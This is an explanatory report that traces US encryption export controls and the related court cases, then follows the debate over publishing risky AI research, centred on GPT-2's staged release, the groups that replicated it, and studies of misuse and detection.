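For companies, the most important export rule concerned key length. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. American officials readily approved exports with keys short enough that a well-equipped agency could try every possibility. For longer keys, they wanted "key escrow", which its supporters later renamed "key recovery". Under this system, an approved body would hold a spare key that investigators could obtain with legal authority.

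| Key length | Possible keys | Treatment of exports in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | Approval within seven days for software using either of two named methods |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | Tightly restricted at first; from January 1997, open for two years to companies that promised to add key recovery |
| 64 bits | about 18 quintillion | Proposed in 1995 as the limit for software with key escrow |
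| Longer | 128 bits gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | From 1997, generally open only to products with key recovery, with special arrangements for users such as banks |

These figures apply to ordinary ciphers, in which the same key locks and unlocks a message. Public-key systems need much longer keys because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. A typical export limit for them was 512 bits. AT&T, for example, used 512-bit numbers in the export version of a secure telephone and 768-bit numbers in a version for American customers.

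In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed how weak 56-bit keys had become by finding one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost $250,000. The machine had searched a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the export controls of the Commerce Department, which was more used to dealing with commercial goods. Companies still needed permission to export strong encryption products. The Commerce Department also exempted source code printed on paper but continued to control the same code in electronic form, even though anyone abroad could scan or retype the printed version to make an electronic copy.

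### What the courts decided about code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In June 1992 he sent the State Department its source code and papers explaining it, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials told him he would need a licence to publish the code, and he sued, arguing that the rules violated his right to free speech. In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel agreed and barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended that order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

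On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The majority found that the rules amounted to a licensing system for publications that gave officials unlimited discretion and did not guarantee authors a prompt decision or review by a judge. This made the rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. In a deliberately narrow decision, the majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, but did not say that all software is speech and did not address compiled programs, the form in which computers run software. The dissenting judge thought that the code's main function was to control a computer.

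In September a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion. The government issued new export rules before the rehearing took place, and the case ended without a binding appeals decision on whether the old rules were constitutional.

The other important case came from Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption code online. Fromer (2001) notes in *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* that the rules then required a licence to export such code to almost every foreign destination. A district court ruled against Junger because it found that source code was not expressive enough for constitutional protection. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for several Midwestern states, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment,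 which guarantees freedom of speech, protects computer source code. But it did not strike down the export rules. It said the evidence did not settle whether national security should outweigh the free exchange of encryption code, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new rules.

Neither of the two cases left a lasting judgment that export controls on encryption were unconstitutional. People often remember them as establishing that code is speech. That is accurate for source code in the Sixth Circuit, but the government can still regulate speech that the First Amendment protects.

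### Why the government gave way

American export restrictions on strong encryption did not stop foreign companies from selling it. Swiss firms already sold secure telephones, and German companies took advantage of the restrictions on their American rivals. American officials lobbied other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of industrialised democracies, to endorse key escrow. Japan's delegates asked what would prevent criminals from using a different system. In guidelines issued in March 1997, the organisation avoided endorsing escrow and recommended leaving the development of encryption to the market.

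European governments had another reason to want strong encryption after 1998, when the extent of ECHELON, an American-led network for intercepting communications, became widely known. A report for the European Parliament said the network was targeting commercial satellite links. Several governments loosened their own rules, which left American exporters at a greater disadvantage.

Online commerce made the limits harder to defend at home. Internet shops and banks needed to protect card numbers and account details, and many of their customers were abroad. A strong system in the United States could not protect a transaction if the customer's browser supported only weak encryption. Many software companies left out security features rather than maintain separate American and foreign versions. This also affected the armed forces, which were buying ordinary commercial software to save money.

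In 1996, an expert panel convened by the National Research Council recommended relaxing the restrictions immediately. Thirteen of its 16 members held security clearances for the study, and one was a former deputy director of the NSA. The panel concluded that the United States would be better off with widespread encryption, even though it would make some police work harder.

By 1999 a bill to loosen the export rules had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The Clinton administration announced similar changes that September, before Congress could force it to. Under the regulations of 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor in export decisions. Officials instead considered whether the buyer was a government and whether the product was a standard retail version or customized for a particular customer. People could also post freely available source code online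 after notifying the government. Some controls remained, but ordinary companies could now export strong encryption.

### What the controls delayed

US controls on software failed to keep strong encryption such as PGP from determined people with an internet connection. They were more effective against companies, which had products to sell and could not ignore the law.

In 1992 AT&T announced a small $1,295 device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. The NSA persuaded the company to put a key-escrow chip, later known as Clipper, in some models. When the government proposed Clipper as a national standard, it received 320 letters from the public and other agencies, nearly all of them opposed. By autumn 1995 AT&T had sold only about 17,000 devices of all kinds, including 9,000 that the FBI bought to try to create a market. Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy ended the first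 secure telephone intended for a mass market. No successor had appeared by 1997.

The government used official standards as well as export law to restrict cryptography. In 1982 it dropped plans for a federal public-key standard at the NSA's request. The older Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely, had a 56-bit key. This was a compromise between the NSA, which wanted 48 bits, and IBM, which designed the standard and wanted 64. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the NSA had weakened the standard, but declassified documents later revealed the compromise.

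It is unclear how much of the delay these policies caused. Encryption did not suddenly become common after the rules changed in 2000. A secure telephone or email program is of little use until other people have one too, and competing products often did not work together. Inman remembered little demand for encryption despite plentiful supply. But the encryption that did spread was built into browsers and mobile phones and worked automatically. Export controls are best able to hold back such products, because large companies make them for customers worldwide.

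The controls also did damage long after they ended. In the 1990s, software makers built support for weak "export-grade" encryption into systems that also offered stronger protection, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that might let an attacker who could interfere with an internet connection force it to use the old 512-bit keys. By then, computers were fast enough to break such keys at modest cost. American officials had meant to weaken the protection of foreign customers, but the flaws put people in the United States at risk as well. Browser makers and website operators had to remove the export-grade option, which had been unnecessary for 15 years.

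### The benefits of letting encryption spread

The case for lifting the controls was unusually strong because encryption is itself a defence. Landau writes that the Soviet Union used information from unencrypted telephone calls to the Department of Agriculture to help it buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973. According to a 1981 study published by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, weak civilian systems might increasingly threaten national security. Inman eventually agreed. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's designs, he said that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

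Encryption also protects criminals and foreign governments from surveillance, so the NSA still lost some intelligence, though outsiders cannot measure how much. Inman, a former NSA director, thought the loss was smaller than he had feared because other countries adopted the new methods slowly. That is his impression, but he had little reason to play down a danger he had once warned about.

Other kinds of knowledge can help attackers far more than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares fields by how easily each side could discover the same thing independently, how well each could use a publication, and whether an effective defence exists. News of a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually fix it and distribute the repair within weeks. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but does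 not help anyone build a better shelter against one.

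## What did people expect AI to learn from these cases?

In February 2017, specialists in AI, security and policy met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. The report that followed, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), had 26 authors from organisations including Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It recommended that AI researchers learn from fields with longer experience of dual-use research.

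The group thought the biologists' argument over "gain-of-function" research was a model of healthy discussion, but saw the export controls on cryptography mostly as a warning. AI and encryption both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore try to control AI as they had controlled encryption. The group advised avoiding that path, or at least taking it very cautiously.

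### Proposals for restraint

Machine-learning researchers often reproduced one another's new algorithms within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues warned that limiting the spread of AI developments would probably be difficult. They still wanted the field to investigate several ways to do it.

One idea was prepublication risk assessment, in which researchers would consider what might happen if a capability became widely available before deciding how much to publish. A vague description of a result helps only a skilled reader, while source code, a trained model and a tutorial together help almost anyone. The group also imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until safeguards were ready but record who had made the discovery. That record would remove one of a scientist's main reasons for rushing to publish, the fear of losing credit.

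The group overstated the case when it described such assessments as already the norm in biotechnology. The NSABB and *Nature* had singled out very few papers for such review. Computer security was a better precedent. Researchers in that field often demonstrate that a flaw exists without publishing a working attack, and some prestigious conferences consider such precautions when they select papers.

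Another proposal was to share dangerous results only with organisations that had good security, followed ethical rules and perhaps agreed to random inspections. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks in similar groups. But Brundage and colleagues left open who would qualify and how members would learn to trust one another. The WHO's experts had been unable to answer similar questions in time for the bird flu papers.

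The group also considered structured access, which it called "central access licensing". A company could limit how fast customers used its model and forbid malicious uses in its terms. But users might still reconstruct the model's abilities from its outputs, and the arrangement would work only while outsiders could not build something similar. It would also put AI services under the control of a few organisations. Some people at the Oxford workshop thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

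Brundage and colleagues raised the possibility of chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original. Such hardware would provide a way to control the spread of model weights.

They expected developers and regulators to increasingly limit access to powerful AI as its dangers became apparent. They did not expect limits on code alone to succeed fully, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded groups could steal what they wanted. They were more hopeful about reducing the risk from less capable people, provided developers also made their systems more secure and policymakers understood the threats.

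OpenAI made a similar forecast about its own conduct in its 2018 charter. The company was then publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter gives no date or threshold, which makes the forecast hard to test precisely, and OpenAI could also publish less for commercial reasons. Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's priorities again in *Our principles* but did not repeat the forecast.

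By the time Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote about AI-generated text, images, audio and video in July 2019, OpenAI had withheld the largest version of GPT-2, and the question was no longer hypothetical. Besides the problem of defectors, they described three other obstacles to restraint:

- Two harmless pieces of research can become dangerous when someone combines them.
- A field can advance in such small steps that no single paper seems to cross a line.
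- The goal of the research can itself be dangerous, since a program that holds a convincing conversation can comfort people or manipulate them.

Ovadya and Whittlestone still thought restraint could reduce harm by slowing the spread of a tool. Before a capability does sustained damage, wrongdoers have to learn about it, find a way to use it and decide it is worth the trouble. Face2Face, a system for changing a person's expressions on video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. By contrast, websites did let anyone generate realistic faces instantly, more than a year after researchers could first do so. People making fake accounts then no longer needed to steal a real person's photograph, a theft that an image search could expose.

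Ovadya and Whittlestone called this progression an "access ratchet", because people can rarely undo wider access to a technology. That makes early action valuable, but early warnings carry a risk. Publicity about voice cloning might give criminals the idea of using it for telephone scams. It might also persuade telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number.

They mostly recommended institutions that AI lacked, including regular workshops, expert reviewers and a system for vetting people who asked for restricted models. At the time, researchers vetted applicants themselves, often by searching for them on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that better procedures could make the field more open, because organisations that had decided on their own to withhold results might then share them with approved people.

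Crootof (2019), a legal scholar at the University of Richmond, wanted the field to agree on rules before it faced many more such decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, she argued that politics and markets favour immediate benefits over distant or widely spread risks. She wanted researchers to consider how likely, severe, lasting and reversible a harm might be, whether its victims could trace it to its source, and what benefits society would lose if the work stayed private.

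Crootof did not settle whether the researchers, their employer, an independent board or a government should make the decision. She also acknowledged that a company might invoke safety to hide a commercial motive. To guard against this, she proposed that researchers disclose what a system could do and why they were withholding it, so that others could criticise unconvincing reasons. Disclosure helps only if the company describes the system honestly, since outsiders cannot examine the model.

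She expected limited compliance with any norm, and suggested strengthening the norm through peer review, research grants, tax incentives and legal liability. Some of these measures go well beyond a voluntary norm, as the American funding rules on pathogen research do.

### When does publication help defenders?

People on both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the field's term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics replied that secrecy protects nobody for long and that defenders need to study an attack. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a way to check whether these arguments applied to AI, because they thought the arguments depended on features of software that AI might not share.

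They considered only deliberate misuse. Publication also brings economic growth, scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so it can be worthwhile even if it increases misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin their analysis with what attackers would have without the publication. Publishing a discovery does little extra harm if attackers would have made it themselves or obtained it from one another. It also does little harm if they cannot understand the research or lack the money and skill to apply it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those capable enough to use a result but not to produce it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

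Different parts of a publication help different people. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who were already close to it, and code is most useful to less skilled users. Weights are especially valuable to people who could not afford to train the model.

Defenders might also have made the discovery on their own, or might already know about the danger. If they learn something new from the publication, its value depends on how many people will work on a defence and whether an effective one is possible. The defence then has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can repair it for all its visitors at once, but changing people's habits or replacing their locks is slow and expensive.

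Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the common argument that a publication is harmless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a community trying to create a norm, because no norm can form if every group publishes on the grounds that another group will. It is less helpful to a laboratory whose rivals have already refused to cooperate, since it can only gain time by withholding.

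#### A software flaw

If a researcher discovers a flaw in a web browser, criminals may find it too, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing the flaw would still help attackers who lack the skill to find it themselves, especially if the publication included code they could run.

But the news may be even more useful to the browser's maker, which might otherwise never have noticed the flaw. Its programmers can often write a repair within weeks. The repair removes the flaw completely, and many users' computers install it automatically. If the researcher warns the company before publishing, attackers have little time to benefit, and the repair is permanent.

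Publishing a weakness helps much less when it is expensive to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels, offices and apartment buildings use. The only complete fix was to replace those systems, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed the customs of his own field.

#### A text generator

Shevlane and Dafoe thought it a mistake to judge the risk of publishing a model only by the most capable attackers. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that writes convincing news stories. A government that spreads disinformation may have the staff to build a similar model, but many smaller groups could not, and publishing the weights would spare them the cost of training one.

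The defenders would often be large technology companies such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and could probably work out the technique themselves, so they would learn less from its publication than a browser maker learns from a report of an unknown flaw.

They would also have no simple fix to distribute, because the weakness is in how people judge what they read. Warning the public might help, but constant suspicion is tiring and can lead people to distrust true information. Shevlane and Dafoe saw the same difficulty in a case where criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, since recognising people by their voices is too useful a habit to give up.

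Software that detects machine-written text might be a partial defence. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that generates fake news for research, found that its detector worked less well on stories that had already passed through it once. The detector improved when the team trained it on many of those stories, but an attacker could keep adapting too. Detection can also be impractical, since checking telephone calls for synthetic voices might require mass surveillance and would sometimes flag real people.

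Some critics had called GPT-2 harmless because its users could not easily control what it wrote. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that later models, including Grover, were already easier to direct, since users could supply details such as a headline. They recommended judging both a paper and the family of models it was likely to lead to.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how much harm any publication had caused. The contrast between the two kinds of repair is the strongest part of their argument. No one yet knew whether the text generator would do serious harm.

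### The case for release

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he thought models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he later accepted that the models were dangerous but considered this a reason for more openness, arguing that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against their misuse.

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind it, estimated how long withholding it might work. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) starts from the previous model, which OpenAI had trained on eight graphics processors in a month. GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so Howard assumed that training it in a month would take 80 processors, which would cost about $50,000 to rent. Trial and error might double that. He expected another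 organisation to need at least a couple of months to replicate the model.

Howard thought the delay was useful because it gave people time to prepare. But a cost of $100,000 would exclude small organisations without stopping a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, which he considered the most likely misuse. He believed the best defence was a large community with access to the same tools, and cited Wikipedia and open-source software as examples of what such communities can build. He did not decide whether OpenAI should release the model, because releasing it and withholding it both seemed likely to end badly.

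*OpenAI*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient by the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang, makes a firmer case for release. Zhang separated technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to the most dangerous destructive technologies, and that declining to publish the details is not enough. Unless some outside force stops the research, he wrote, others will replicate any discovery in years, "if not months".

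Zhang thought publicity was a better protection against deceptive technologies than secrecy. Stalin could remove his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren alter them, and people learned to be sceptical. Zhang expected people to adjust to synthetic text and speech in the same way. He would accept a short delay before release if OpenAI committed to a date.

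Another writer objected in a reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's comparison also does not address the downside of scepticism. A reader who doubts every photograph is harder to fool, but also harder to convince with a genuine one.

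Howard disagreed with Shevlane and Dafoe mainly about who the defenders were. If large platforms do most of the defending, they can manage without public weights, but withholding a model weakens the defence if journalists, small companies and volunteers matter as much as Howard believed.

Critics of restraint also worried that it would concentrate power. Whittlestone and Ovadya acknowledged that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and countries disproportionate control over AI. They thought independent institutions with clear procedures could reduce this danger, partly by preventing laboratories from using safety as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

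The fear that restriction would concentrate power and the prediction that it would fail can both be correct if models are expensive to replicate, because restriction then excludes small groups while rich companies and governments catch up. The two would conflict if anyone could quickly reproduce a model, because its owner would then gain little by withholding it. Export controls on cryptography had also worked unevenly, holding back companies more than individuals.

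### Predictions to check

Some of these writers made firm forecasts, while others only described what they feared. Events could confirm or refute each of the following:

1. Developers and regulators will limit access to powerful AI more than they did in 2018, as Brundage and colleagues expected.
2. Limits on code alone will not keep it from determined, well-funded groups, another of their forecasts.
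3. OpenAI will publish less of its research than it did in 2018, because of concerns about safety and security.
4. Unless someone forcibly stops the research, other groups will replicate a withheld AI discovery within a few years at most, as Zhang predicted. For GPT-2, Howard expected this to take at least a couple of months and cost about $100,000.
5. Defences against AI misuse will usually be slower and more expensive to spread than software repairs, so publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. This was Shevlane and Dafoe's tentative view.
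6. Synthetic text, speech and images will lose most of their power to deceive once the public knows about them, as Zhang argued.
7. Withholding AI research will give a few wealthy groups and countries disproportionate control over the technology, the danger that Whittlestone and Ovadya described.
8. Other researchers will follow OpenAI's example and end the field's open-source culture, which Zhang feared.

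## What did GPT-2's staged release test, and who followed it?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a few lines of writing for a page or more. Users often needed several tries to get a good result, and the model made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable.

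OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post announcing GPT-2, that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions, with 117 million parameters. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began calling the approach "staged release", published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. On 20 August it published the third version, with 774 million. It released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI revised its parameter counts slightly, so some accounts give the two smallest versions as 124 million and 355 million.

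OpenAI hoped to learn from how people used each version of GPT-2 before it decided about the next. That would work only if nobody else published an equivalent model first. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, so the staged release also tested whether they would hold back when asked.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

Fear of misuse was only one of the reasons OpenAI's staff gave Shevlane. During 2018, employees tried out the model and grew uneasy as it improved in training. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, he used it to generate false stories about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, and his colleagues became more worried when he shared such samples.

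Staff also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron expected AI progress to keep accelerating. He thought the field had to start changing its publication habits while doing so still seemed "like a big joke", or it would not be ready in five years, when it might matter a great deal. Another employee agreed that the decision was partly symbolic.

Competition affected the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron concluded that Google was working on the same thing and would not try an unusual release, and that OpenAI should therefore set the terms of the discussion first.

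Shevlane conducted the interviews between 2019 and 2021, mostly after the outcome of the release was known. But OpenAI had already written in the announcement that the field would need to settle its publication norms, so its staff did not invent that motive afterwards.

OpenAI also had to decide which of the model's abilities were both dangerous and new, which is hard in a field that advances in small steps. One researcher mocked the decision to withhold GPT-2, noting on Twitter that it had improved on the previous record in a word-prediction test by only 0.8. Google's BERT, which anyone could download, was already about as good at tasks such as classifying text, which governments can use for surveillance. Withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent that use, so OpenAI concentrated on text generation, where its model had a clear lead.

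### What other groups did with their models

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The company found these conversations difficult because they concerned other organisations' unreleased systems and it often didn't know whom to contact. The table lists some of the groups that trained comparable or larger models.

| Date | Group | Largest model | What the group did with its weights |
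|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, similar in size to the full GPT-2 | Sent them to researchers who asked; published them in September |
| June 2019 | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | 1.5 billion parameters, but weaker than the smallest GPT-2 | Planned to publish them, then decided not to |
| June 2019 | Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion parameters | Kept them private |
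| August 2019 | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion parameters | Kept them private but published the training code |
| August 2019 | Two students at Brown University | 1.5 billion parameters | Published them |
| September 2019 | Salesforce | 1.6 billion parameters | Published them |
| January 2020 | Google | 2.6 billion parameters | Kept them private |
| Early 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion parameters | Kept them private |

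Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought the biggest danger was keeping such models from researchers, who would then have no defence ready when attackers built their own. His group had asked to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version. The group built Grover and its detector in less than two months. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

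Zellers trusted the detector, and Shevlane had the impression that he would happily have published the largest model immediately. He waited because other language researchers considered such models dangerous and he did not want to "rub people the wrong way". His concession was limited, because his team published its training code, which OpenAI had not done. The team released the largest Grover in September because, it said, similar models were available.

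Leahy was an undergraduate who distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding its model out of greed. He spent around 200 hours on his copy and announced in June 2019 that he would publish it on 1 July unless someone could change his mind. OpenAI replied almost immediately. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and two of the model's creators spent an hour explaining their concerns, citing the disinformation Russia had spread online when it annexed Crimea. Leahy liked them but still planned to publish.

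Buck Shlegeris then tried a different argument. He was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. He told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that the important question was whether AI researchers would learn to let one another take time over safety before someone built a truly dangerous system. Leahy changed his mind at once, as he did not want to become known as the first person to break that norm.

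By then Leahy had discovered that his model did not work well. A commenter on *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post named after the essay in which he announced his decision to withhold the model, wrote that his restraint was purely symbolic and might have spared him embarrassment. In *Addendum*, a note evaluating the model, Leahy gave two reasons for withholding it despite its flaws. He thought others might use it as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message in any case. Zellers believed that Leahy had got nearly everything right and could have fixed the model with more data and another month or so.

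The episode is good evidence that argument can persuade a hostile stranger, but the method would be hard to use widely. OpenAI could find Leahy only because he announced his plan. Shlegeris said he would not have contacted him otherwise.

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, gave no such warning. They too had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access. They emailed some of its creators for technical advice, received no reply and published their copy on 22 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that nobody had yet released a model of that size. The students presented their work as a test of staged release, and thought that staged release had failed because the model was too easy to replicate.

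Estimates of the cost of replicating GPT-2 vary widely. The two students used computing time with a list price of about $500,000, but they wasted most of it on ten versions, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000. Salesforce researchers put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000. Howard's estimate of $100,000 falls between Gokaslan's figure and Salesforce's, and he was right that replication would take at least a couple of months.

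Users could steer Salesforce's model, CTRL, more easily than GPT-2, for example by requesting text in the style of an online conspiracy theory forum. Its makers argued that publishing it would let other scientists check their results and help them build defences. They also wrote that scientists could not be expected to regulate themselves. Shevlane considers this a circular reason for a group of scientists to publish.

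Google's cloud-computing business helped undermine the experiment. It gave Leahy free computing time worth about $43,000 and also supplied computing time to the Brown students. The Grover and Salesforce teams thanked it for technical help. Google makes AI chips that compete with NVIDIA's, and researchers who build on a model find it easiest to keep using the chips its code was written for. According to Gokaslan, the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly because it did not want press coverage about handing out "dangerous compute". Meanwhile, other Google researchers were building a chatbot that they later decided not to release, citing concerns about safety and bias.

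### Why companies were more cautious

Most of the companies in Shevlane's account, though not Salesforce, followed OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own GPT-2 and promised in May 2019 not to publish a larger version before OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much of OpenAI's work. The employee added that everyone expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm, thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but limited its release out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter carefully. Facebook withheld a poker program that could beat the best human players, reportedly because people might use it to cheat online.

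Shevlane attributes this to the structure of these companies, which review papers before publication and can forbid employees to publish. Their lawyers, press officers and policy staff also have reason to worry about bad press. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish. Nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at one leading AI conference in 2020, whereas the NSA dealt with a few dozen cryptographers in the early 1980s.

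The companies behaved as a norm would require, but few of them seem to have given up much by doing so. NVIDIA makes money when people train large models on its chips, so publishing the code served its interests better than publishing the weights. Hugging Face expected to wait only a few months. How much the companies gave up is hard to say, because Shevlane could not interview the people behind the Google, Microsoft and Facebook models. For NVIDIA's and Microsoft's reasons he relied on Cameron, who had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked.

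### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI had little evidence at first. In April 2019, one of Cameron's colleagues alarmed him by pointing out that they were far from having enough research to make good decisions. The company recruited four outside groups, which studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output.

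Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious.

In November, OpenAI reported the Cornell team's credibility scores for three of the four versions. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. This reasoning is sound if the full model is compared only with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had itself chosen to publish in August. But the full model was considerably more convincing than the 355-million version published in May.

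The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and fraudulent emails but found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of the period, so the finding is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

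Detection proved difficult. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which was too low a rate for the volume of text online. If a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a site with a million genuine posts a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily. OpenAI thought a useful system would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. Text from larger models was harder to identify, and anyone could adapt a model to make its writing harder to recognise. The company recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about a text's origin.

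OpenAI published the full model anyway. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August but said it wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

### The researchers' objections

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. The company had briefed journalists before the announcement, and some of them had tried the model while scientists outside the company could not. It was also raising money and moving away from its non-profit structure. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its model dangerously capable without also claiming a breakthrough. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got too much credit, so they readily took the warning as a boast. Some worried that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment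 and a collapse in funding.

The charge was partly fair. OpenAI's staff wanted attention because they were trying to warn the public and governments as well as other scientists. Cameron was pleased that the publicity had changed how the press covered AI and made companies more careful. Neither he nor his colleagues described raising money as a motive, though employees would have little reason to volunteer it.

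The complaint about access was stronger. Apart from a few partners, AI researchers had to wait for each version along with everyone else, and many saw it as their job to find out what a new model could do. They argued that one laboratory could never test a system as thoroughly as a whole field. OpenAI responded by publishing large samples of the model's writing and a standard legal agreement that others could use to share models privately. One of its policy staff also told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use a model to topple a government in East Africa, which experts on disinformation were better placed to judge.

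A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that openly releasing a model would show whether people could misuse it, but by then it would be too late. Even so, keeping researchers out created a practical problem for OpenAI, because the Grover team and the Brown students both built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. OpenAI avoided some of this trouble with GPT-3 in 2020 by letting outsiders study it through its online service.

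Other critics denied that laboratories should be responsible for misuse at all. Several of Shevlane's interviewees thought governments should punish harmful uses and researchers should simply explain the technology. The Salesforce team developed this argument further. It estimated that adapting BERT to a new task cost only about $3, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model. The team argued that users would therefore change a published model in ways its makers could not foresee, so governance should focus on those users. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost, arguing that a laboratory that spends heavily on a model and then publishes the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use it.

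The disagreement is about what a laboratory can do before release. If few others can afford to train an equivalent model, the laboratory's decision about release matters a great deal. GPT-2 was a poor example for OpenAI's side, because students with free computing time could build something close to it within months.

### Attempts to create a norm

In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, invited researchers and managers to a dinner about publishing risky work. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. One guest, a leader at a major company laboratory, left keen to consider adding such a check to the laboratory's review process.

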